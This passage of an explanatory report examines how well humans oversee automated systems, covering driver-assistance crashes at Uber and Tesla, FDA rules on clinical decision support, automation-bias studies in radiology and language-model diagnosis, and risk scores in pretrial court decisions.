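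| 0.2 | sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gradually | looking at the road |
| 0.02 | hands over control | turns the steering wheel |

The system detected the woman early but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path.

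Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary braking. It expected the operator to take over during that second if the danger was real, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late to prevent it, so the car only began to slow down, although hard braking would have softened the impact.

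The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off because Uber disabled them whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and its brakes would have engaged 1.4 seconds before. Even with no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation was Volvo's own and assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by the British firm Thatcham Research gave similar results. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and made the two systems work together.

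The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. Two seconds leaves little margin, since the 62 mean takeover times for Level 2 in Zhang and colleagues' data average 2.14 seconds. But even late braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

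This is a discount in the sense used for the 737 MAX, because Uber accepted a delay and limits on automatic braking on the assumption that the operator would respond quickly. Uber had evidence against that assumption. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban, even though it seldom checked the camera footage. In autumn 2017, it cut the crew of each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car and installed cameras that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds.

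### Tesla's Autopilot

One crash cannot show how often drivers fail to respond, and the operator in Tempe was breaking her employer's rules. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, has been involved in far more crashes, and many of the drivers had done what Tesla required of them. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had struck emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it expanded the investigation, now numbered EA22-002, to examine whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous by "undermining the effectiveness of the driver's supervision".

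Tesla checked attention by requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Fortune (2022) reported that in many of the crashes the drivers had complied but still took no action. In the crashes with available video, drivers should have seen the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact. The steering wheel could detect a hand, but not whether the driver was looking at the road.

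NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. NHTSA set aside 489 of them because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. These crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

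Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least ten, and for less than two seconds in only eight. Investigators could tell how the driver had responded in 135 crashes. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of these, and steered that late or not at all in 78%. The usual problem was therefore inattention rather than slow reflexes.

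A different design fault contributed to another 111 crashes. A driver who turned the wheel far enough, perhaps by accident, switched off the automatic steering but left the automatic speed control running. The car could then drift out of its lane while the driver believed it was still steering. In 43 of the 55 crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, the driver had overridden the steering less than five seconds earlier. Some other manufacturers' systems suspended automatic steering while the driver steered and then resumed it.

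These figures do not show how often drivers catch hazards, because they leave out the hazards that drivers noticed in time. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, show that drivers often intervene without waiting for the system. They analysed 6,206 takeovers on real roads, after excluding planned manoeuvres such as turns and lane changes. In 65.6% of the takeovers in which the driver braked or steered, the driver had started to do so before the assistance switched off. The recordings came from cars with openpilot, a driver-assistance system that enthusiasts install themselves, so these drivers may be more attentive than most.

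But Wang and Zhou's data cover only takeovers and NHTSA's cover only crashes, so both omit system errors that the driver didn't correct and that didn't lead to a crash. Some of the takeovers may also have been unnecessary. To estimate a catch rate, researchers would have to identify all the system's errors in a continuous record of driving, regardless of outcome, and count how many the driver corrected.

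### From the driver's duty to the car's design

For years the driver's legal duty to stay attentive substituted for requirements on the car. US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. A driver who stopped watching the road was violating the conditions of use, so a crash could look like misuse of a sound product. In Tempe, too, the law regulated the driver more closely than the system. Arizona prohibited drivers from watching video, but the NTSB found that NHTSA's guidance on automated vehicles provided no way to evaluate a driving system, and it also criticised the state's oversight of testing.

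In 2022, NHTSA investigators examining Tesla's Autopilot wrote that driver misuse did not necessarily rule out a defect in the system, as Fortune reported. They also compared Autopilot with rival systems and found that it combined weak checks on drivers' attention with unusually permissive operation. The name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much, and the car's resistance to manual steering could discourage them from taking part in the driving.

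On 12 December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall covering every model it had equipped with any version of Autopilot. Tesla accepted that the system's controls might be insufficient for assistance that requires constant supervision. The remedy was a software update that added controls and alerts to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA had come to treat driver inattention as something a manufacturer should foresee and design against. It now states that Level 2 cars need checks on driver engagement and limits on use that suit both the system and what drivers expect of it.

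When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it said it would open another into whether the recall had worked, according to The Washington Times (2024). As of October 2026, it is unclear whether the agency has reached a conclusion. NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, which the driver must also supervise. In the crashes it reviewed, glare or airborne particles such as dust had degraded the cameras' performance, and the system failed to detect this or warn the driver until immediately before the crash. The agency has upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The issue is whether the car gives the driver a usable warning, since even an attentive driver cannot easily tell what a camera has stopped detecting.

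Courts and prosecutors have differed on who is responsible. Prosecutors in Arizona decided in 2019 not to charge Uber over the death in Tempe, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, the driver admitted he had been reaching for his dropped phone. A federal jury nevertheless assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla in August 2025 and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. Such a verdict gives manufacturers a financial reason to improve their designs but does not specify what a safe design is.

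UN regulations, which apply in the European Union and many other countries but not in the United States, set requirements that a car must meet before it goes on sale. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The car must use at least two signs, such as blinking and head movements, to check that the driver is available. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must stop itself, normally starting no earlier than ten seconds after the request. Assuming lognormal response times, about 1 driver in 125 in the reading experiment would still not have responded by then. The regulation requires the car to handle such cases rather than requiring drivers to respond faster, although stopping in a motorway lane has its own risks.

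Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems. The car must monitor whether the driver is watching the road, warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds, and escalate the warnings if the driver does not respond. Gaze is a better measure of attention than a hand on the wheel, but the operator in Tempe looked down six seconds before impact, so a five-second warning would have sounded only about one second before the car hit the woman. The warning would have been more useful earlier in the trip, during the 26.5-second glance. An eye-tracking camera also may not detect that a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about something else.

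### Is assisted driving safer overall?

Manufacturers reply that investigators see the crashes that assistance fails to prevent but not the ones it prevents. Tesla publishes crash rates that are lower with Autopilot than without it. NHTSA's investigation cannot refute this claim because it lists crashes without comparing them with unassisted driving. Assisted driving could be safer on average even though some drivers die in crashes that an attentive driver would have avoided.

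Tesla's comparison cannot confirm the claim either, because drivers use assistance mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Suppose that assistance has no effect on safety, and that cars crash 0.5 times per million miles on motorways and twice per million miles elsewhere. If 90% of assisted miles but only 30% of unassisted miles are on motorways, the overall rates are

assisted: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65 crashes per million miles;

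unassisted: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.55 crashes per million miles.

Assisted driving then appears more than twice as safe, although it makes no difference on either kind of road.

The way Tesla counts crashes adds more uncertainty. According to NHTSA, Tesla largely receives data only on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. Tesla can also miss severe crashes if the car has no mobile connection or the impact damages its antenna. These gaps matter less in a comparison between Teslas, since they affect both sides, but they would seriously distort a comparison with a national rate based on police reports.

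A fair test would compare the same models, all with automatic emergency braking active, on similar roads and with similar drivers. A manufacturer could use software to switch on assistance for a random half of consenting owners, then compare all crashes above a fixed severity between the two groups. It should count every mile both groups drive, including those the first group drives without assistance, which would also capture crashes just after the driver takes back control. These crashes can be numerous, since Wang and Zhou found that when a car was still closing on the one ahead at the handover, the danger often increased in the next few seconds.

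Even if assistance passed this test, regulators would still need to know whether stricter monitoring of drivers makes it safer, because a system can be safer than unassisted driving and still cause deaths that better monitoring would have prevented. To find out, the manufacturer would have to give both groups the same assistance and vary only the monitoring.

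## Medical decision support: the doctor who is expected to check

A doctor considering a computer's recommendation usually has more time than a driver whose car has drifted out of its lane, and has years of training in the judgment the computer is meant to provide. If any operator can reliably check a machine, a doctor should be able to. American law relies on this expectation. Software that advises health professionals can be exempt from medical device regulation if it lets them examine the reasons for its advice. Software that gives the same advice to patients still counts as a device, so the exemption depends on the professional's judgment.

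### Four criteria for leaving device regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and many devices need its clearance or approval before they go on sale. In December 2016 Congress removed some software from the legal definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act. One provision covers clinical decision support, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on it. A software function escapes the definition if it meets all four of these criteria:

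1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support a health professional, or give the professional recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
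4. It is intended to enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

Because of the first criterion, programs that read scans remain devices. The exemption mainly covers software that works on records and text, such as a program that warns of drug interactions or lists treatments for a diagnosed disease. Congress also allowed the government to return a function to regulation, after notice and comment, if the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

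The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating who should use the software and for which patients, what data it needs, how they built and validated the algorithm, and what is missing or unusual in the current patient's data. These recommendations are not binding, and a developer may enable independent review in some other way.

In the FDA's worked examples, a program that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease qualifies for the exemption because it names the practice guidelines behind the list, shows how the patient's data match them, and indicates missing data. A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram does not qualify. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but the program does not adequately disclose its inputs, the make-up of its datasets or the variables that most influenced a recommendation. The FDA objects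 only to the inadequate disclosure and gives no error rate for either program. A developer could apparently get the mammogram program exempted by telling doctors more, even if the program made as many mistakes as before.

### Being able to review and actually reviewing

The fourth criterion concerns what the software makes possible, so a developer can satisfy it without showing that any doctor reviews the basis for a recommendation. In the kidney example, the FDA assumes the doctor's performance, writing that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines. The agency adds that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether they meet the criterion, but doctors who find and understand an explanation in such a test could still follow most wrong recommendations at work.

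Reviewing also takes time. A doctor who receives 20 recommendations a day and needs three minutes to study the basis of each would spend an hour on full review. If the software is nearly always right, the doctor will probably skip most of that review, in line with the findings of Parasuraman and Manzey, so even an excellent explanation may go unread.

A doctor who does read it may still be unable to judge the advice, as Bainbridge warned. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on liability for misdiagnosis, applies a similar argument to large language models. Such a model produces its answer through probabilities over successive pieces of text, which a clinician cannot usefully inspect. If the clinician asks for reasons, the model generates an explanation that can be as fluent and as wrong as the answer. Its citations may be invented, or they may be real but fail to support the claim,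 and a clinician can find this out only by looking up each one.

The argument is strongest if "basis" means the process that produced the answer. A doctor who doesn't know how the model works can still check its recommendation against the patient's record and a guideline, as they would a colleague's suggestion. But this requires most of the work that the software was supposed to save.

Regulators may not apply the criterion strictly. NarxCare is a commercial product that gives American clinicians a score for a patient's risk of opioid misuse. According to *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, it has bypassed premarket review, although users may not be able to review the basis of its proprietary scores independently. The article also describes mounting reports of patients who were denied pain treatment because of a score. Those reports do not establish how often the scores are wrong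 or how often clinicians overrule them, and without premarket review nobody was required to measure either rate.

The FDA considers anyone licensed, registered or certified to provide care a health professional, including physicians, technologists and clinical social workers. Developers must name the intended user, but the criterion sets no standard for how well that user detects errors.

### The guidance from 2022 to January 2026

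The FDA published draft guidance in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022. It replaced that version on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new text with changes on 29 January. The table compares the 2022 text, as transcribed in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, with the current text.

| | September 2022 | 29 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-critical decisions | fail criteria 3 and 4 | fail criterion 4 |
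| Automation bias | explained under criterion 3, also relevant to 4 | explained under criterion 4 |
| A single recommendation | fails criterion 3 | fails criterion 3, but no enforcement if it is the only clinically appropriate option |
| Risk scores | fail criterion 3 | no general statement; no enforcement in some examples |
| Explaining the algorithm | summary of its logic or methods | summary of the general approach, in suitable detail |

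In 2022 the FDA treated automation bias and time pressure as reasons to doubt that software merely supports a professional. It wrote that users are more likely to accept software's output uncritically when it gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and that urgency worsens this bias because users have too little time to consider other information. Software that gave one specific answer or served an urgent decision therefore failed the third criterion.

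The 2026 text still defines automation bias and keeps the sentence about urgency, but both now appear under the fourth criterion. The FDA considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when it judges whether a professional can review the basis for the software's recommendations. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* describes the discussion of these two factors as removed, but it was only moved. The FDA did remove the warning about single answers.

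National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) noted that the version of 6 January still indicated in at least one place, perhaps through an oversight, that time-critical software fails the third criterion. The version of 29 January no longer has that line in its discussion of the criterion. In its slides for a public meeting in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA confirmed that it had dropped the limitation from the third criterion and would still consider time pressure under the fourth.

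The FDA still holds that software with one specific output fails the third criterion, but under a new policy it will not enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The policy covers a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It also covers one that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If that program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, however, it fails the fourth criterion, so the policy does not apply and the FDA will regulate it. An alarm for sepsis or stroke remains a device partly for the same reason.

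On this point, the FDA's rule agrees with the evidence on operators. The agency does not assume that a doctor in a hurry will check, so it withholds the exemption in that case. It could also withhold it in other conditions where operators are known to check poorly.

### Looser, or much the same?

In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), lawyers who advise device companies, think the FDA is now reading the exemption more broadly and is more willing to leave alone software that does not qualify for it. They support lighter oversight of low-risk software, but they ask whether the agency has to some extent put innovation before patient safety, since risk scores and likely diagnoses can harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".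 According to another National Law Review article, the agency had rejected a petition against the 2022 guidance as recently as January 2025, and then relaxed some of the positions it had just defended.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift. In its reading, the FDA has kept its interpretation of the statute but chosen not to enforce it against some products. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* likewise describes more flexibility but no wholesale revision. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, but calls the change on single recommendations a significant departure.

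Little has changed for urgent software. It already failed both the third and fourth criteria under the 2022 guidance, so, as Gonzalez and Newberger observe, the same products were devices before and after the change. But developers of software that gives single recommendations or risk scores can now sell some products without premarket review, although the FDA can reverse its decision not to enforce that requirement.

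The condition attached to that forbearance, that the recommendation be the only clinically appropriate one, is weak. Neither Covington nor the National Law Review could find a test for it in the guidance. The condition is also circular. A doctor's check matters most when the software has picked the wrong option or overlooked a second one, and in those cases the condition is not met. But nobody can know that without knowing that the software is wrong, and the developer decides on the product's status before any doctor has used it with a patient.

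People could similarly disagree about the shorter explanations. A less detailed summary gives the doctor less to review, but doctors are unlikely to read a long technical description, and the FDA now asks developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overload. Only a test with doctors could show which version leads them to catch more errors.

Cooley notes that the FDA still supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004, and sees this as a weakness in the agency's case. The citation is weak, but there is better evidence from medicine, and it gives more reason for concern than the 2004 paper did.

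### What radiologists did with wrong suggestions

Most of this evidence comes from scans, which the first criterion excludes from the exemption. The evidence is still relevant to the exemption because a radiologist can examine the image directly, which gives more opportunity for independent review than any label does.

In the best-known experiment, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews this study. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, assuming those columns describe these 40 mammograms.

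| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions alone were right in 28 of the 40 cases, or 70%. By this rough calculation, only the very experienced readers did better, by about one percentage point. The other groups would have scored higher by copying every suggestion. They caught some errors but also changed roughly a fifth of the correct suggestions.

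The AI was simulated, however, and its 30% error rate is high for a product that a hospital would buy. The figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how well the same people would have read without any. A wrong category on the scale also does not always mean a missed cancer. Still, although experience reduced the effect, even the most experienced group left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected.

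*Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports a second experiment, in which 40 clinicians judged 200 knee MRI scans for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, once with AI help and once without. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, which over 8,000 readings means about 290 errors instead of about 1,020. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI help, or about 130, to automation bias. The AI therefore prevented several times as many errors as it caused.

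The knee study therefore supports using the AI, but it does not show that the clinicians were a good check on it, because it included no comparison with the AI alone. The researchers proposed changing the AI rather than the clinicians, by withholding a range of outputs they had identified as especially likely to mislead. They estimated from the same data that this would cut automation bias by 41.7%, but they did not test it on new readers.

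Doctors also err by trusting an AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not reliably do so, because the radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own impressions and treated the two as if they were independent evidence.

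The second mistake, taking the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, can make a radiologist twice as confident as the evidence allows. Suppose that a disease has a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and that a suspicious finding by either the radiologist or the AI triples the odds. If the two findings are independent, together they raise the odds to 9 to 9, a probability of 50%. If both come from the same ambiguous shadow on the image, the second adds no evidence, and the odds are only 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

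Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

### Newer software and language models

Those experiments used AI from several years ago, or none at all. AI has become more accurate since, so there are fewer errors to catch, but newer studies do not suggest that doctors have become much better at catching them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm et al., 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. Each radiologist read every scan with and without a real AI product, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there. These false marks raised the radiologists'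 suspicion of an aneurysm, but the study is too small to show reliably how often this happens.

Language models are closer to the software that the exemption covers, because they work on written case histories. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For one group, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with correct recommendations.

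Although the physicians knew that AI makes mistakes, had no patient waiting, and could use their usual reference works, the wrong advice still harmed their reasoning. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so its results cannot be used to predict the harm from a model that errs in one case out of 50. The trial also had no group that worked without AI.

Researchers often suspect that a language model's fluent, confident prose worsens automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

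### A screening trial that measured the whole procedure

In contrast to these results, the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was a large success. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two screening procedures in 2021 and 2022. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the system also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

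Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) then reported the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
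|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported procedure found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no loss in specificity. The interval cancers matter most, because many of them are cancers that screening missed. Their rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The investigators had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and they could. The trial shows that the procedure is about as safe as the old one by this measure, but not that it reduces interval cancers.

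The extra detections need similarly careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed between screenings. Most of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or, in some cases, would never have caused harm. Earlier detection can help women whose cancers would have been found later, but women whose cancers would never have caused harm are treated unnecessarily.

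This procedure can work even if radiologists are as suggestible as the experiments indicate, partly because it relies less on them to correct the AI. In the mammogram experiment, safety depended on readers contradicting a wrong rating. In MASAI, a radiologist still read every image, and the AI's score was mainly used to move the second reader from images where cancer was unlikely to those where it was most likely. If a low score made the remaining radiologist less careful, the harm was limited as long as few low-scoring images contained a cancer.

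The other part is how the investigators judged success. They counted cancers in both groups and waited for those that screening had missed, so the results already included the effects of every lapse of attention, wrongly followed mark and needlessly dismissed warning. They did not need to assume a catch rate or know *d* or *f* in the formula for joint errors, because they measured the combined result directly. They also compared that result with current practice, in which two unaided radiologists miss cancers too. The quality of the checkers therefore does not by itself determine whether a procedure passes such a test.

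MASAI tested one AI system in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced readers corrected less than half as many wrong suggestions as the most experienced readers did. A hospital that used the same software with novices, or dropped the second reader for the highest scores, could not assume the same result, because MASAI did not test those procedures.

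A language model can check decisions that a clinician has already made, which reverses the usual roles. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a language model that reviewed their notes in the background and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians who rated a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the model. Patients' own reports of their recovery did not clearly differ between the two groups. OpenAI, which made the model, took part in the study.

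At first the Nairobi clinicians left many of the most serious warnings unresolved. The clinics noticed because they recorded how clinicians responded, and they used coaching and feedback until more of the warnings led to a change. Under the American exemption, a developer can sell decision support without collecting a record of clinicians' responses.

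## Risk scores in courts and public agencies

A judge who doubts a pretrial risk score cannot check it the way a radiologist can check an AI's mark by looking at the scan again, because the score predicts what an arrested person will do over the coming months. American courts use risk scores mainly to decide whether to release people awaiting trial and to sentence people found guilty. Child-welfare and benefits agencies use related programs. In all these settings an official makes the final decision, and courts, agencies and software vendors have cited that official's discretion as protection against the program's mistakes.

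### How a pretrial score reaches the judge

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a formula for estimating the risk of releasing someone before trial. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded its development, and dozens of American jurisdictions have adopted it. As Greiner, Halen and colleagues explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (2020), the formula assigns points for a person's criminal history, current charge and age, and converts them into two scores from 1 to 6. One score estimates the risk that the person will miss a court date, and the other the risk of an arrest or citation for a new crime. A separate flag marks a raised risk of violent crime. The formula does not use race or gender.

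A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, combines these results with local law, policy and resources to produce a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the recommendation is either cash bail, which the person must deposit to get out of jail, or a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return to court. Court staff gave the judge (a court commissioner) a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the record they were based on.

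*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Lawyers sometimes described the arrested person's job, family and time in the area, and the law required the judge to consider such ties along with the risks. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. The arrangement therefore relies on the judge to recognise a wrong recommendation using information that the formula leaves out.

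A judge can err by following a wrong risk score or by overriding a correct one, for example by demanding bail from a harmless person whom the formula rated as high-risk, or from someone whom it rightly rated as low-risk. Research on automation bias mostly concerns the first error, but studies of courts have also found much of the second.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents from around the world that prescribe or recommend human oversight of programs used by governments. Of these, 23 were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten were manuals, policies and court rulings on criminal-justice risk scores and a child-welfare score, both controversial. Green sorted the documents by what the person overseeing the program is supposed to do.

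| Approach | Documents | What the person should do | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | take some part in the decision, or reconsider it on request | a token role is enough to escape the restriction |
| Emphasise discretion | 14 | override the program where professional judgment requires it | people tend to override the wrong outputs |
| Require "meaningful" input | 7 | have authority to disagree, understand the program and weigh all relevant information | authority, explanations and instructions do not reliably improve decisions |

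All ten documents on the controversial tools emphasise discretion. Northpointe, which developed the sentencing score COMPAS, acknowledged that its program makes mistakes and encouraged staff to override it "as appropriate". This advice helps only if staff can tell when an override is appropriate, and Green concludes from the research that people usually cannot. In London, for example, police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. Explanations can make matters worse, since in some experiments they increased people's trust even in wrong recommendations.

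Green's second argument is that a requirement for oversight makes flawed programs acceptable. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required warnings to accompany the score and relied on judges to use their discretion. It also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, yet the court defended the score's use by saying it had not changed this one. The court relied on the judge's discretion when it could have required the score to be more accurate, which is an example of the substitution described earlier.

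Oversight can also shift blame onto operators. Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, and the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had been careless, but they had not chosen to rely on a system with that error rate.

The survey covers what policymakers have written. Its proportions should not be generalised, because Green found the documents by searching recent legislation and selecting two disputed kinds of tool. His argument about legitimacy depends on his empirical claim. If judges caught most wrong scores and seldom overrode correct ones, a score that would be unacceptable on its own could be acceptable when a judge reviews it. Green accepts that better design may improve oversight, but he wants agencies to show evidence that oversight works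 before they adopt a program.

He makes a stronger case against guidance that treats frequent disagreement as a sign of genuine oversight. Some regulators warn that if officials almost always agree with a program, its decisions may count as fully automated. But an official can pass this test without any skill. Suppose an official reviews yes-or-no outputs from the machine described earlier, which makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and reverses one output in ten at random. On average, this corrects 5 errors and creates 95 new ones.

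### Overrides by lay people and judges

Green draws partly on his own experiments with Chen, in which lay people made predictions using risk scores. Advice from an algorithm can improve such predictions, but Green reports that people typically misjudged when and how far to depart from it. They also showed racial bias in how they used the advice. Asking people for a preliminary judgment before showing them the score helped, but explaining the algorithm did not.

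In later experiments with simulated pretrial decisions, Green and Chen found that a risk score led people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. This effect is subtler than accepting a wrong score. A judge might read a score correctly and still neglect the harm of jailing a parent with a job, because the printout gives a number only for the risk. Since simulated decisions have no consequences for anyone, the experiments may exaggerate or understate what happens in court.

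Field studies that Green reviews, including Stevenson's study of Kentucky, found that judges in several American jurisdictions often override an algorithm's recommendations to release people, and so detain more people than the algorithm would. Albright's separate study of Kentucky found that the racial gap in detention widened after the state introduced a risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises her two explanations: judges in whiter counties followed the score more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

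Unequal treatment of people with the same score is a serious problem, but a judge who overrides a recommendation to release someone is not necessarily wrong. The judge may know about a threat that the formula does not include. Researchers also cannot directly check whether each detention was necessary, because they cannot observe what a detained person would have done if released.

Researchers have two main ways around this difficulty. The first is to use differences between judges. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, the outcomes of people whom a lenient judge releases indicate what similar people whom a strict judge detained would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang use such differences to compare judges' overrides with the algorithm's recommendations. The second is to run an experiment that randomizes whether the judge sees the score.

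### The Dane County trial

Dane County ran the first such experiment with a modern risk score in real cases, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Clerks calculated the PSA for every eligible case but printed it for the judge only if the case number was even. Imai and colleagues analysed the first year's data, which covered 1,891 people. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) then compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations in both groups, including those the judge never saw.

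| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Recommendation was cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Recommendation was a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

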